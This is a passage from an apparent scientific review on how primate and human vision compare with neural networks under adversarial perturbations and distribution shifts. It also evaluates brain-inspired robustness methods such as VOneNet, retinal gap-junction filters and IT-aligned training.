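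The boundary between the two also depends on the image. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports an informal observation that perturbations within the usual limit of 8/255 sometimes changed what people saw. This is consistent with Bartoldson and colleagues' finding that people made errors on attacked CIFAR-10 images.

### Making images easier to recognise

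A perturbation can also strengthen the correct category, which avoids the dispute over labels. Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2025), in *L-WISE*, used a robust ResNet-50 to change photographs in ways that raised the model's score for the correct category. When people identified 16 kinds of animal from images shown for 17 milliseconds, their accuracy rose from 75% on the originals to 84% on images with changes of ℓ2 norm 20. Three ordinary methods of photo enhancement made larger changes, with average norms between 26 and 106, but did not improve accuracy significantly.

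The researchers then tested whether altered images could help beginners learn unfamiliar categories. People practised on 128 images with feedback, then classified 40 unaltered images without feedback. The categories were four species of moth in one task, four types of skin lesion in another, and two types of colon growth in a third.

The training started with a perturbation budget of 8, and the budget halved after each block of 16 images until the last two blocks, which used unaltered images. The early blocks also contained mainly easy images. The same network identified these by their high scores for the correct category, since people are more often right about images with high scores.

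| Training | Test accuracy, moths | Test accuracy, skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 47% | 38% |
| Altered images, with shrinking changes | 58% | 45% |
| The same altered images in shuffled order | 53% | 39% |
| Easy images first | 49% | 44% |
| The same selection in shuffled order | 58% | 45% |
| Altered images and easy images first | 60% | 47% |

Guessing would give 25% accuracy on both tasks. Talbot and colleagues report that the margin above chance grew by 58% for moths, 72% for skin lesions and 33% for colon tissue. For skin lesions, that is a rise of about nine percentage points in accuracy. The combined method also shortened training by 20% to 23%. Its accuracy was not significantly higher than that of the best single method, so the experiment doesn't show that learners need both.

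The result for altered images alone is the most relevant to human perception. Because the test images were unaltered, the perturbations must have helped people learn something true of real moths and lesions. For example, they enlarged the wing spots of one moth species. Changes of size 8 or less can therefore affect features that people use, at least when people have up to ten seconds to look and get feedback on their answers.

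*L-WISE* (2024), a preprint, discusses in an appendix whether the perturbations exaggerate features already in the image or add "hallucinations" (features of things that were not in front of the camera). Some altered images seemed to have bolder contrasts and exaggerated features in the parts that matter for the category. But large changes can remove real variation. They tended to turn harmless moles into similar smooth blobs, which could leave a medical student unprepared for how varied such moles are.

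### Brain responses to adversarial images

Brain scans could help show whether a perturbation changes the response of a person's visual cortex when it doesn't change their answer. For *Dissociable Neural Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Images in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2021) scanned three people, one of them an author, while they looked at 40 photographs and two adversarial versions of each. One version looked almost the same as the photograph, but AlexNet misclassified it. The other looked like noise to people, but AlexNet gave it the photograph's label with over 99% confidence.

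The researchers measured how much the brain's response differed between each pair of images in a set of 40, giving 780 differences per set, and compared these differences across the three sets. In V1 to V4 and the lateral occipital cortex, the pattern of differences for the slightly altered photographs was much closer to the pattern for the originals than the noise images' pattern was, which matched what people saw.

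AlexNet gave a similar result in its first seven layers, where the noise images were no closer to the photographs than the slightly altered images were. The noise images were closer only at the output. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a mismatch between the network's representations and its answers, and as a difference from the brain. But it could also mean that a small shift in a representation is enough to change the readout, even if the overall pattern of differences stays much the same.

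For the same reason, the scans cannot rule out a small shift towards the wrong category in people. The perturbations also came from AlexNet, a standard network, so they may have been too weak to affect people. In 2025, *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* still described the effect of targeted noise on responses in human brain scans as unknown.

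## How primates cope with unfamiliar kinds of images

Most evidence on how primates cope with shifts such as fog, heavy noise or a change from photograph to drawing comes from experiments in which people and networks classified the same distorted pictures. Recordings from monkey and human neurons help explain some of the results.

### The human lead and how it shrank

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), Geirhos, Temme and colleagues compared people with three networks (GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152) on photographs from 16 everyday categories. They distorted the photographs in twelve ways, for instance by removing the colour, lowering the contrast or adding noise, and collected about 83,000 human answers. People coped better than the networks with almost every distortion.

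Training on distorted images helped the networks, but only narrowly. Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* (2019) describes a network that, after training on images with one kind of noise, classified new images with that noise better than people did. It failed completely on a second kind of noise that looked practically the same to people.

Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues repeated the comparison in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) with newer networks, some trained on far larger collections of images. The best networks were now more accurate than people on most of the distorted test sets, although people had seen each image for only a fraction of a second. The networks and people still made different errors.

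Li and colleagues gave people more time in their tests on LAION-C, the six artificial distortions designed to be rare even on the web. Nineteen students looked at each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose one of 16 icons. They earned a small bonus for each block of images on which they did well. They had practised on other distortions but not on the ones in the test. Random guessing would be correct 6.25% of the time.

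| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best network | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% | 28.0% |
| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% | 18.8% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% | 20.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% | 23.4% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 21.2% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 7.0% |
| All six | 47.0% | 55.2% | 67.5% | 19.9% |

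People still do far better than a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet, the kind of network they clearly outperformed in 2018. But the best network, a very large one trained on web images, beats the average person by 20 points. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models from 2024 that also handle text, scored 54.1% and 50.2%, slightly above the average person.

The "best person" column is less certain than the rest because each student saw two of the six distortions, so only about six people saw each one. A larger group would probably include someone better, but it is unlikely to include anyone who could match 98.6% on the checkerboard.

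The networks' advantage comes almost entirely from the last three distortions, which cover parts of the image or change its brightness from square to square. At the highest intensity, the stickers hide about 92% of the object. Li and colleagues suspect that networks then rely on the background, as someone might guess "boat" from a patch of water. That is a legitimate strategy, but it would fail for a boat on a trailer. On the other three distortions, people and the best networks perform similarly, and people do better than every network on the strongest version of the vertical lines.

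### The same accuracy with different errors

A person and a network can both classify 80% of a set of images correctly and fail on different ones. Error consistency measures how far two observers err on the same images, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of images on which the two observers agree, meaning that both are right or both are wrong. The share expected by chance, p_e, follows from their accuracies a₁ and a₂:

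p_e = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

Suppose a person and a network each classify 80 of 100 images correctly. If their errors are unrelated, both will be right on about 64 images and both wrong on about 4, so p_e is 0.68. The score then depends on how many of their 20 errors fall on the same images:

| Errors in common | Images on which they agree | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 68 | 0 |
| 10 | 80 | 0.38 |
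| 20 | 100 | 1 |

κ cannot reach 1 when two observers differ in accuracy. If the network is right on 95 of 100 images and the person on 80, κ is at most 0.35, even if the person also fails on all five images that the network gets wrong. As a network becomes more accurate than people, its κ with them therefore tends to fall for arithmetical reasons alone.

On LAION-C, Li and colleagues found values up to about 0.45, roughly the same range that Geirhos and colleagues found in 2021 with older networks and other images. They conclude that networks have become more accurate without becoming more human-like, and they write that better performance on these images now indicates a *less* human-like system.

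Even these modest values may overstate the resemblance, because Li and colleagues compared each network with one list of all the human answers, which mixes mild and severe distortions. Two observers could both be right on 90% of mildly distorted images and 30% of severely distorted ones, with unrelated errors within each group. Over equal numbers of mild and severe images, they would agree on 70%, where 52% would be expected from their overall accuracy. Their κ would be 0.38 only because both find severe distortions harder.

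Xu and colleagues avoid much of this problem by comparing people and networks separately at each level of human difficulty. They used the human data from the 2021 study, in which four people saw each distorted condition, and left out the conditions where people did no better than chance. They also measured misclassification agreement, which is how often two observers choose the same wrong category when both are wrong. Error consistency does not measure this, because it counts two observers as agreeing if one calls a blurred dog a cat and the other calls it a chair.

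People agreed with each other more than they agreed with almost any network, and no network came close to the human level overall. The true difference is probably larger than the measured one, because careless slips by either person lower the agreement between two people, while only one person's slips can lower the agreement between a person and a network.

Under moderate distortion, people tended to fail on the same images and often gave the same wrong answer, as if something in the distorted image had misled them. As the distortions grew stronger, their errors varied more from person to person. The patterns of confusion depended more on how hard a condition was than on the type of distortion, such as blur or noise.

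Which networks resembled people most depended on the difficulty too:

- Networks trained on images together with text had relatively human-like errors throughout.
- Convolutional networks did well under moderate distortion but not under severe distortion. Under strong blur or noise, their error consistency with people was close to zero.
- Vision transformers, which use self-attention in place of convolution, had the least human-like errors under moderate distortion, although they were often more accurate than the convolutional networks. Under severe distortion they matched the networks trained with text.

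These families also differ in their training data, so the ranking does not show that the architecture itself is responsible.

### Which category gets mistaken for which

Errors also have a direction. An observer might mistake 12% of distorted dog images for cats but only 4% of distorted cat images for dogs, a difference of 8 percentage points. Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, calculated such differences for all 120 pairs of the 16 categories in the 2018 experiments. They call the share of pairs with any difference "breadth" and the average size of those differences "strength".

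| Observers | Breadth | Strength (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71% | 4.2 |
| All networks together | 54% | 14.1 |
| Networks trained on one distortion | 50% | 3.0 |
| Networks trained on mixtures of noise | 58% | 2.5 |

In most pairs of categories, people mistake one category for the other slightly more often than the reverse. Networks show this imbalance in fewer pairs, but more strongly, because a network that cannot recognise an image tends to give one of a few answers. Those answers change with the distortion. A network might call most noisy images bottles and most low-contrast images clocks, whereas people's most common wrong answer changes less often.

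Training networks on distorted images removed their strong preferences, but their confusions were still not as broad as people's. These networks also made fewer errors than people, which by itself would make the differences between those errors smaller.

The finding about breadth is less secure than the finding about strength. Breadth counts every difference, however tiny, so it rises with the number of answers collected. People who cannot recognise an image also have to guess, and scattered guesses produce small accidental differences in nearly every pair. Strength separates even individual people from networks. Each person averaged between 2.4 and 4.3 points, while the three original networks and a group trained on distorted images averaged between 12.1 and 15.4.

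Caglar and colleagues ran the same analysis on 15 newer networks, and none of the families had a human-like pattern, even the networks that rank as most human-like on error consistency. A network can therefore fail on many of the same images as people and still give different wrong answers.

The pattern of errors affects how much a wrong answer reveals. If a network calls every unclear image a bottle, that answer gives almost no information about what the image showed, whereas someone who confuses dogs mainly with cats has still narrowed it down to an animal. In simulations with accuracy held equal, Caglar and colleagues found that broad, weak preferences preserved more information about the true category than strong preferences for a few answers. In the data from real people and networks, most of the link between these preferences and the information preserved disappeared once they took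 accuracy into account.

### Silhouettes, textures and broken outlines

People are still clearly better than neural networks at recognizing objects when only the overall shape is left. Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues compared people with more than 200 networks of many designs in a study published in *iScience* in 2026. cash.ch's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* reports that they altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some became black silhouettes, and others kept only a texture, such as fur, with no outline. In a third kind, many small objects filled the picture, which preserved their inner details but destroyed the usual outline.

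No network matched the human pattern across all these conditions, and networks consistently did worse than people on silhouettes. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers filled the outlines of animals and objects with small crosses. People still named the animals and objects easily, but most networks failed, labelling cats and butterflies as crossword puzzles, window grilles or chain mail. Networks trained on images and text had more human-like accuracy overall, but lost this advantage when the task depended on overall shape.

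This is compatible with LAION-C, where networks beat people on objects almost completely covered by stickers or geometric shapes. Those coverings leave small pieces of the original photograph intact, and a network can use each piece separately. Silhouettes remove this local detail, as do the vertical lines in LAION-C, and people were still ahead on the strongest version of the lines.

A common explanation is that networks rely on texture where people rely on shape. Geirhos and colleagues proposed it after asking why slight noise hurt networks so much, and tested it with pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) disputes this, because such pictures force a choice between two cues without measuring how much a network needs either. Its experiments suppressed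 shape, texture or colour one at a time, and showed that convolutional networks depended mainly on local shape, such as the form of an ear or a wheel. Kato and He's results fit either account, since a silhouette removes texture and most local shapes, and the small crosses add misleading local shapes.

Broken outlines test whether an observer can join local pieces into a whole. *Contour integration in humans and CNNs* (Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 50 people and 1,038 networks recognised objects from 12 categories, such as bananas and shovels, in black-and-white pictures with fragmented contours. People's accuracy rose from about 20% to about 80% as more of the contour appeared, while most networks stayed near chance (about 8%). However, *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues, 2025) reports that networks trained on around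 five billion images began to approach human accuracy. The human lead on outlines may therefore shrink with scale, as the lead on noise and blur did.

All these comparisons involve people, and monkeys may behave differently. According to Wang (2026), in *Visual Categorization*, monkeys can extend many category rules, such as animate versus inanimate, to new images but fail on rules that depend on human culture. In this respect they behave more like networks trained on images alone than like people. Some of the apparent robustness of human vision could therefore come from knowledge that other primates lack. Such knowledge might also explain why networks trained with text make more human-like errors.

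### What IT neurons tolerate

Researchers studying the cortex have most often varied an object's position, its size and the clutter around it. These changes are common in everyday life, so they test the cortex's tolerance of variation more than its response to unfamiliar images.

An IT neuron's firing rate depends on where an object appears. The neuron might fire 80 times a second to a car and 20 times to a face at the centre of gaze, but only 40 and 10 times when they appear off to one side. It still fires more to the car than to the face. If most neurons keep the same ranking of objects across positions, a weighted sum of their rates can identify the car in both places, even though each neuron's rate changes.

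Clutter causes more trouble. *Multiple object response normalization in monkey inferotemporal cortex* (Zoccolan, Cox and DiCarlo, 2005) found that a neuron's response to several objects shown together is close to the average of its responses to each one alone. A neuron that fires 80 times a second to a car and 20 times to a cup will fire about 50 times a second when both are shown. A third object alone might also produce 50, so this neuron's firing rate isn't enough to distinguish that object from the car and cup together.

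*Trade-Off between Object Selectivity and Tolerance in Monkey Inferotemporal Cortex* (Zoccolan, Kouh and colleagues, 2007) reports that the neurons that responded to the fewest objects tended to be the least tolerant of changes in those objects. IT contains both selective and tolerant neurons, so the population's tolerance is not simply that of a typical neuron.

Experience can change this tolerance quickly. In *Unsupervised Natural Experience Rapidly Alters Invariant Object Representation in Visual Cortex* (2008), Nuo Li and James DiCarlo showed monkeys an object away from the centre of gaze and, at one position only, swapped it for a different object while the monkeys' eyes were moving towards it. Within an hour or two, IT neurons' preference between the two objects weakened at that position, but not at another position where no swaps had been made. The visual system seems to learn that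 views seen in close succession belong to the same object. If so, IT's tolerance reflects the changes an animal has seen, and there is little reason to expect it to extend to unfamiliar ones.

### Hard images take longer

Monkeys can find a core recognition task hard even when they know the objects. In *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical…*, Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019) found hundreds of images that primates recognised much better than feedforward networks did. They matched these with control images that primates found equally hard but the networks handled well. Then they recorded activity in IT and measured how soon a readout of it could identify the object as accurately as the monkeys did.

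That took about 30 milliseconds longer for the images on which the networks failed. Because the images were matched, the delay was not simply due to some being harder for the animals. Thirty milliseconds is long enough for recurrent processing, in which signals pass back and forth between neighbouring areas or within one area.

Ordinary feedforward networks also predicted the later part of the IT response poorly. Very deep networks and shallower networks with recurrent connections predicted it better. Extra layers may therefore have much the same effect as repeated passes through fewer layers, so the result does not show that a machine needs recurrence to recognise these images. The brain has a limited number of areas and may use recurrence in place of depth.

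A delay alone could have other causes, such as slow feedforward neurons. In *Fast recurrent processing via ventrolateral prefrontal cortex…*, Kar and DiCarlo (2021) therefore tested one possible source of recurrent signals. They used a drug to silence parts of the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain that exchanges signals with IT. After this silencing, IT activity carried less accurate information about the object more than 150 milliseconds after an image appeared. The monkeys also made more errors, mainly on the images that IT normally solved late. Their IT activity and choices became more like those of a feedforward network.

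This is good evidence that a single feedforward pass is not enough for some images. But the images were hard examples of a familiar task, and nobody has shown in the same way that monkeys need recurrence for an unfamiliar *kind* of image, such as a silhouette.

### When the model fails and the neuron does not

Madan, Xiao and colleagues (2024) collected IT recordings from seven monkeys for *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models for the Ventral Visual Cortex*. Their dataset, MacaqueITBench, covers more than 300,000 presentations of 8,233 natural images. They fitted encoding models to the responses to some images and tested the models on other images that differed in a chosen way, such as in contrast, hue or brightness.

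The models predicted these responses much less well than responses to images like the fitting images. In the worst cases, their performance fell to about 20% of its usual level. The drop was larger when the test images were further from the fitting images in a network's representation.

This result concerns the models and does not show a failure of IT. Suppose a neuron's firing rate rises in proportion to contrast, reaches 60 spikes per second at 50% contrast, and stays there at higher contrasts. A model fitted only to low-contrast images will learn the proportional rise and predict 120 spikes per second at full contrast, twice the actual rate. The neuron's response is still orderly, and may be more useful for recognition because it no longer changes with contrast.

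A model could equally well predict responses that are useless for recognition. If a neuron stopped responding to objects in fog, an accurate model would predict no response. To measure the robustness of IT itself, researchers would have to fit a readout that identifies objects from IT's responses to one kind of image, such as photographs, and then test it on responses to another kind, such as drawings. Majaj and colleagues tested readouts on objects that varied in position, size and angle, but they fitted the readouts to images that already included such changes.

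The attacks on IT neurons also relied on encoding models, which predict responses to unusual images poorly. This is another reason to treat the measured sensitivity of IT as a lower bound.

### One look at the original

Mooney images are photographs reduced to black and white patches with no greys. Most people cannot tell what such an image shows until they see the original photograph, after which the object is obvious. In November 2026, Marcelo Armendariz, Gabriel Kreiman and colleagues published recordings of single human neurons during this change. La Opinión's *Del caos a la imagen en un instante* gives the main results. The researchers recorded 1,104 neurons in 13 people with epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures. The neurons were in the occipital cortex, which contains the early visual areas, and the medial temporal lobe, which is important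 for memory.

The participants saw the Mooney images, then the original photographs in shades of grey, and then the Mooney images again. They recognised 4% of the Mooney images the first time and 83% the second time, compared with 93% of the photographs. After they had seen the original photograph, the same black and white patches evoked neuronal activity more like the activity that the photograph evoked.

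The 4% score is hard to reconcile with the belief that primate vision copes with any kind of image. These people had a lifetime of experience with the objects, and their later score shows that the patches contained enough information for recognition. But neither the first pass through their visual areas nor whatever recurrent processing followed it was enough. They failed in the way networks are usually criticized for failing, on a new kind of image that they could learn to handle.

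Participants scored 83% after they had just seen the original photographs. A network trained on each photograph and then tested on its Mooney version would have had similar help. Distributional robustness in the usual sense would mean recognising new Mooney images, which the first score suggests people mostly cannot do. Still, the participants needed only one brief look at each photograph, which is remarkably little training, and earlier studies found that the effect can last for weeks.

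Even after participants had seen the original, recognizing a Mooney image was not a fast, one-way process. They took longer to name it than a photograph, and neurons in the occipital cortex needed more processing time. Neurons in the medial temporal lobe responded even later, which suggests that this region does not start recognition. In the Harvard Brain Science Initiative's *How One Glimpse Changes Our Neurons and What We See*, Armendariz proposes that the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, may recognize the images through its own back-and-forth processing, without help from memory structures.

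Timing is weaker evidence than the experiment in which Kar and DiCarlo silenced a brain area. Signals that arrive late cannot start a process, but the recordings covered only two regions, so the feedback could come from elsewhere. The recordings also do not show where the brain stores what it learned from the photograph. The medial temporal lobe might help store this information during the first look, even if it plays no part in the first moments of later recognition.

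First-pass processing and stored experience are therefore hard to separate in ordinary tests of human robustness. People do well on silhouettes, but they have seen shadows, road signs and cartoons all their lives. On LAION-C, whose distortions few people can have seen before, the average person was right less than half the time. Researchers could measure how much of people's advantage over networks on outlines comes from experience by testing animals raised without pictures or silhouettes, or by giving networks and people the same number of examples of a completely new kind of image and comparing how quickly each improves.

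## Whether borrowing from the brain makes networks robust

Researchers who regard primate vision as robust have tried to build parts of it into networks. Some have copied an early stage of the visual system or trained networks to match recordings from the cortex. Others have imitated the development of infants' sight or replaced ordinary units with oscillating ones. Most report higher accuracy under attack. These gains mean little if the attack was not adapted to the new component, since unusual components often mask the gradients that many attacks use. They also mean little if plain noise or blur would have improved accuracy as much. Adversarial training is a useful baseline because it borrows nothing from the brain.

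### A fixed copy of V1

In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) first measured how well 30 ImageNet networks predicted the responses of 102 neurons in macaque V1, and how accurate the networks remained under very weak white-box attacks. The correlation between the two was 0.85, or 0.73 without the three adversarially trained networks. The researchers then built a model of V1 directly into a network.

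The result, VOneNet, replaces the first block of a standard network with a stage that has three parts:

- Gabor filters, each of which responds to stripes of one orientation and width in a small patch of the image. The researchers drew the filters' settings from published measurements of V1 neurons.
- Simple and complex cells. A simple cell passes on its filter's output when that output is positive. A complex cell combines two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart, so it responds to the stripes wherever exactly they fall.
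- Random noise, whose variance equals the unit's response. Spike counts in V1 vary in roughly this way.

The filters stay fixed while the layers above them learn from ImageNet as usual. The average response is 0.324 spikes in 25 milliseconds, so the noise has a standard deviation of √0.324, or about 0.57 spikes, which is larger than the response. Later layers can average much of the noise out, because the stage has 512 units at each of 56 × 56 positions.

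Noise also makes gradients vary from run to run, so Dapello and colleagues averaged ten gradients at every step of projected gradient descent (PGD). Accuracy kept falling as they raised the budget and eventually reached zero, as it should if the attack works. They compared four versions of ResNet-50:

| Version | Ordinary images | White-box attacks | Common corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.6% | 16.4% | 38.8% |
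| Adversarial training at 4/255 | 62.4% | 52.3% | 32.3% |
| Training with added noise and restyled images | 74.1% | 17.3% | 52.6% |
| V1 stage | 71.7% | 51.1% | 40.0% |

The V1 network nearly matched the robust one under attack and was much more accurate on ordinary images. But the attacks were weak, with ℓ∞ budgets from 1/1020 to 1/255, at most a quarter of the budget used to train the robust network. Even so, they lowered the V1 network's accuracy by 20.6 points and the robust network's by only 10.1, so the robust network would probably have a clear lead at 4/255. On corrupted images, the V1 stage raised accuracy by just 1.2 points.

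Most of the gain depends on the noise. Without it, accuracy under attack dropped by 30.6 points, to about four points above the standard network's. But adding the same noise to a standard ResNet-50 after its first block produced less than half of VOneNet's improvement, averaged over attacks and corruptions.

The finer details of V1 seem to matter less. Drawing the filter settings evenly from the biological range, instead of from the measured distributions, did not clearly change accuracy under attack. The versions with and without noise also predicted V1 responses about equally well, although one was far more robust. A network's match to V1, at least as measured by this test, therefore cannot explain its robustness.

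Some of the gain could have come from the noise merely disrupting the attack's gradients. To check, Dapello and colleagues switched the noise off during both the attack and the test, which left a fixed network with exact gradients. More than half of the gain remained, so training with noise had made the later layers more stable.

Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, left all seven VOneNet models out of a large comparison because AutoAttack would not run on them. They attribute this to altered or masked gradients and suggest that earlier tests may have overestimated the models' robustness. This is reasonable, but they did not measure how large any overestimate might be. The version of AutoAttack that averages gradients over many runs would be a fairer test of a noisy network.

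### Electrical coupling in the retina

Yue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries*, modelled an earlier stage of vision. Gap junctions connect photoreceptors in the retina to their neighbours and let current flow between them:

current into cell i from cell j = g (Vⱼ − Vᵢ)

Here V is a cell's voltage and g is the conductance of the junction. Current flows from cells with higher voltage to neighbours with lower voltage, so isolated differences fade and the image becomes smoother. The model has one cell for each pixel, simulates 300 milliseconds of activity, and passes each cell's peak voltage to a conventional network.

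Yue and colleagues tested the retinal filter on greyscale CIFAR-10 images attacked with PGD, which could change each pixel by up to 0.03, or about 7.7/255. A ResNet-50 with the filter classified 47.5% of the attacked images correctly, compared with about 10% when JPEG compression or fewer grey levels replaced the filter. Adding random black and white pixels to the training images raised the accuracy of the network with the filter to 83.1%.

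That would be well above the best adversarially trained network on RobustBench, which scores 73.71% on colour images at a slightly larger perturbation budget. But the researchers computed the perturbations on the network alone and filtered the images afterwards, so this was in effect a transfer attack.

Yue and colleagues then rewrote the filter as a recurrent network with 600 time steps, so that gradients could pass through it. Attacks that used these gradients eliminated the gain in robustness. The researchers conclude that the gap junctions probably mask the true gradient.

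They also argue that this protection may be real in animals, because no signals run from the cortex back to the retina. But an attacker doesn't need such a pathway, because they can compute gradients through a good model of the retina, as Elsayed and colleagues computed perturbations through a model of the eye's blur.

### Training networks to match IT

Nobody knows the circuits of later visual areas well enough to copy them the way VOneNet copies V1. Researchers can instead train a network to reproduce recorded activity. In 2019, Zhe Li and colleagues trained networks to resemble mouse V1, which made them more robust to noise and white-box attacks on greyscale CIFAR images.

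Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, used recordings from macaque IT. They trained networks to keep recognising objects while making a late layer more like IT. In outline, the loss is

loss = classification loss + weight × mismatch between the layer and IT

The mismatch measures how much the similarities between images differ between IT and the network. If two images evoke similar activity in IT, they should also have similar representations in the network. This avoids the need to pair individual units with individual neural sites.

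The networks that became more like IT also matched human behaviour more closely and were more robust to adversarial attacks. Dapello and colleagues measured similarity to IT using recordings from animals whose data they had not used in training, so the networks had not simply fitted the peculiarities of a few electrodes. The improvements carried over to images with different statistics, but not to object categories missing from the neural recordings.

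The failure on new categories suggests that the network learned something about the particular objects the monkeys saw. If the neural data had acted only as noise that steadied the whole network, every category should have benefited somewhat. The method is therefore hard to scale, since protecting a classifier with 1,000 categories might require recordings for most of them.

The sensitivity of IT may also limit the method. Guo and colleagues found that single IT sites were slightly more sensitive to perturbations than the units of robust networks. Copying those sites perfectly would therefore not make a network's units less sensitive than adversarial training already does, though the population as a whole could still be more robust.

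### Guidance from human brain scans

Neural guidance applies the same idea using human brain scans. It trains the layer just below a network's classifier to match scans from one area of the human ventral stream while the network learns to classify images. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026, *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages in neurally guided deep convolutional networks*) studied models trained this way, each guided by one of seven areas.

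Networks guided by later visual areas were more robust to PGD over a range of budgets. Guidance from the temporal-occipital region, the last of the seven, helped much more than guidance from V1. Networks trained to match random noise gained less, as did networks trained on real scans shuffled so that each image was paired with the brain's response to a different one. The benefit therefore depends on how the brain responds to each image. Guidance is used only during training and adds no randomness to the finished network, so gradient masking is less likely than in VOneNet.

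The weak effect of V1 is consistent with the VOneNet result. Guidance imposed V1's activity on the layer just below the classifier, where the representation must separate categories for the classifier to work. VOneNet puts V1 at the front of the network, matching its early position in the brain's visual pathway.

One proposed explanation for the gain is that guidance changes which spatial frequencies networks rely on. Spatial frequency is the number of light and dark cycles that fit across an image. Low frequencies carry broad shapes and high frequencies carry fine detail. Earlier experiments found that human recognition depends mainly on a "human channel" of middle frequencies, from 28 to 56 cycles per image. Guidance might make networks rely more on this channel, or on the lowest frequencies.

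The correlations supported both possibilities. Shao and colleagues estimated which frequencies each network relied on from the perturbations that fooled it, since an efficient attack concentrates on the frequencies to which the network is most sensitive. Across the guided and control networks, robustness had a rank correlation of 0.98 with reliance on the human channel and 0.87 with reliance on frequencies below 3.5 cycles.

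They then tested whether these preferences cause robustness. They trained new networks without brain data, replacing 30% or 50% of the training images with versions that kept only a chosen band of frequencies intact. In the other bands, they preserved the strength of each frequency but shifted its stripes to random positions, which destroys shapes.

| Band left intact | Robustness compared with ordinary training |
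|---|---|
| Human channel | Lower, and lower still with more altered images |
| Low frequencies | About the same or slightly higher |
| Human channel and lowest frequencies | Lower |

The manipulation did make the networks rely more on the intended bands. The low-frequency networks shifted much more than the guided networks but gained less robustness, even though the preference for low frequencies had correlated with robustness at 0.98. This result is a reason to be cautious about similar correlations, including the one that inspired VOneNet.

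Shao and colleagues think that guidance instead changes how categories are arranged in the representation. Earlier work on the same networks found that guidance clusters each category's images more tightly and makes categories easier to separate with a flat boundary. Networks given only the coarse geometry of the human representation also showed part of the effect. This account is plausible, but it needs a direct test like the one the frequency account failed. Shao and colleagues also did not compare guided networks with an adversarially trained one, so the practical value of guidance is hard to judge.

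### A developmental visual diet

Human infants see a blurred, low-contrast world with little colour, and their vision takes years to mature. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, tested whether networks would benefit from a similar start. They gathered measurements of human vision from birth to the age of 25 and turned them into a schedule for altering training images:

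- Blur stands in for poor acuity and decreases with age.
- To imitate weak contrast sensitivity, the program deletes spatial frequencies whose strength in the image falls below a threshold. This threshold drops with age.
- Colour starts at zero and gradually increases to its full strength.

In the main version, each pass through the training images counted as two months of life. The researchers always tested the networks on images without these alterations.

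The diet made the networks rely much more on shape to recognise objects. When shape and texture pointed to different categories, a standard ResNet-50 followed shape in 34% of the cases where it chose one or the other. The diet raised this to 83%, compared with about 96% for adults. It also reduced ordinary accuracy by 4.3 points. On severely degraded images, the diet-trained network was about twice as accurate as the standard one under noise, blur and bad weather, and three to four times as accurate under distortions such as pixelation and heavy compression.

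Accuracy under PGD rose from 11% to 39%, but the strongest attack changed each pixel value by at most 0.001. That is about a sixteenth of the usual ImageNet limit and a quarter of the smallest change an 8-bit image file can store, so saving the altered image in an ordinary format would usually erase the change. Lu and colleagues also report better results under three "black-box attacks", but these were forms of random noise not chosen to fool the network, so they measure resistance to corruption.

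The results depend on more than blur. Networks that received only the blur schedule followed shape 41% of the time, compared with 73% for the contrast schedule alone and 85% for all three together. The contrast schedule also contributed most to robustness, while blur helped mainly with blurred and compressed images. Presenting the simulated ages in random order weakened the preference for shape compared with the natural order, so order seems to matter for that preference. This finding does not show that order also matters for resisting attacks.

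The researchers also trained comparison networks adversarially, with perturbation budgets of 0.001, 1/255 and 4/255. These networks did well against white-box attacks, but the diet worked better against most natural degradations. It gave about twice the accuracy under severe impulse noise and took less than a quarter of the computing time. It therefore looks more promising for handling distribution shifts than for replacing adversarial training.

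### Oscillating units

The network of Habibi and colleagues borrows from the brain more loosely. It scored 76.63% on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 8/255 without adversarial training. Each unit turns at its own rate, like the hand of a clock, while neighbouring units pull it towards an arrangement consistent with theirs. If a perturbation pushes a few units off course, the others may pull them back. The first stage of training, in which the network predicts altered views of images, draws on a theory of how the hippocampus predicts events.

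Habibi and colleagues tested the two ingredients separately:

| Network | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 82.17% | 0.31% |
| ResNet-50 with predictive training | 82.04% | 0.17% |
| Oscillators alone | 84.99% | 64.98% |
| Oscillators with predictive training | 86.81% | 76.63% |

Predictive training helped only when the network had oscillators. But the accuracy under white-box attack is almost certainly too high. A good white-box attack should do more damage than a transfer attack, yet perturbations computed on a standard ResNet-50 reduced the full network's accuracy to 70.59%, six points below the white-box result.

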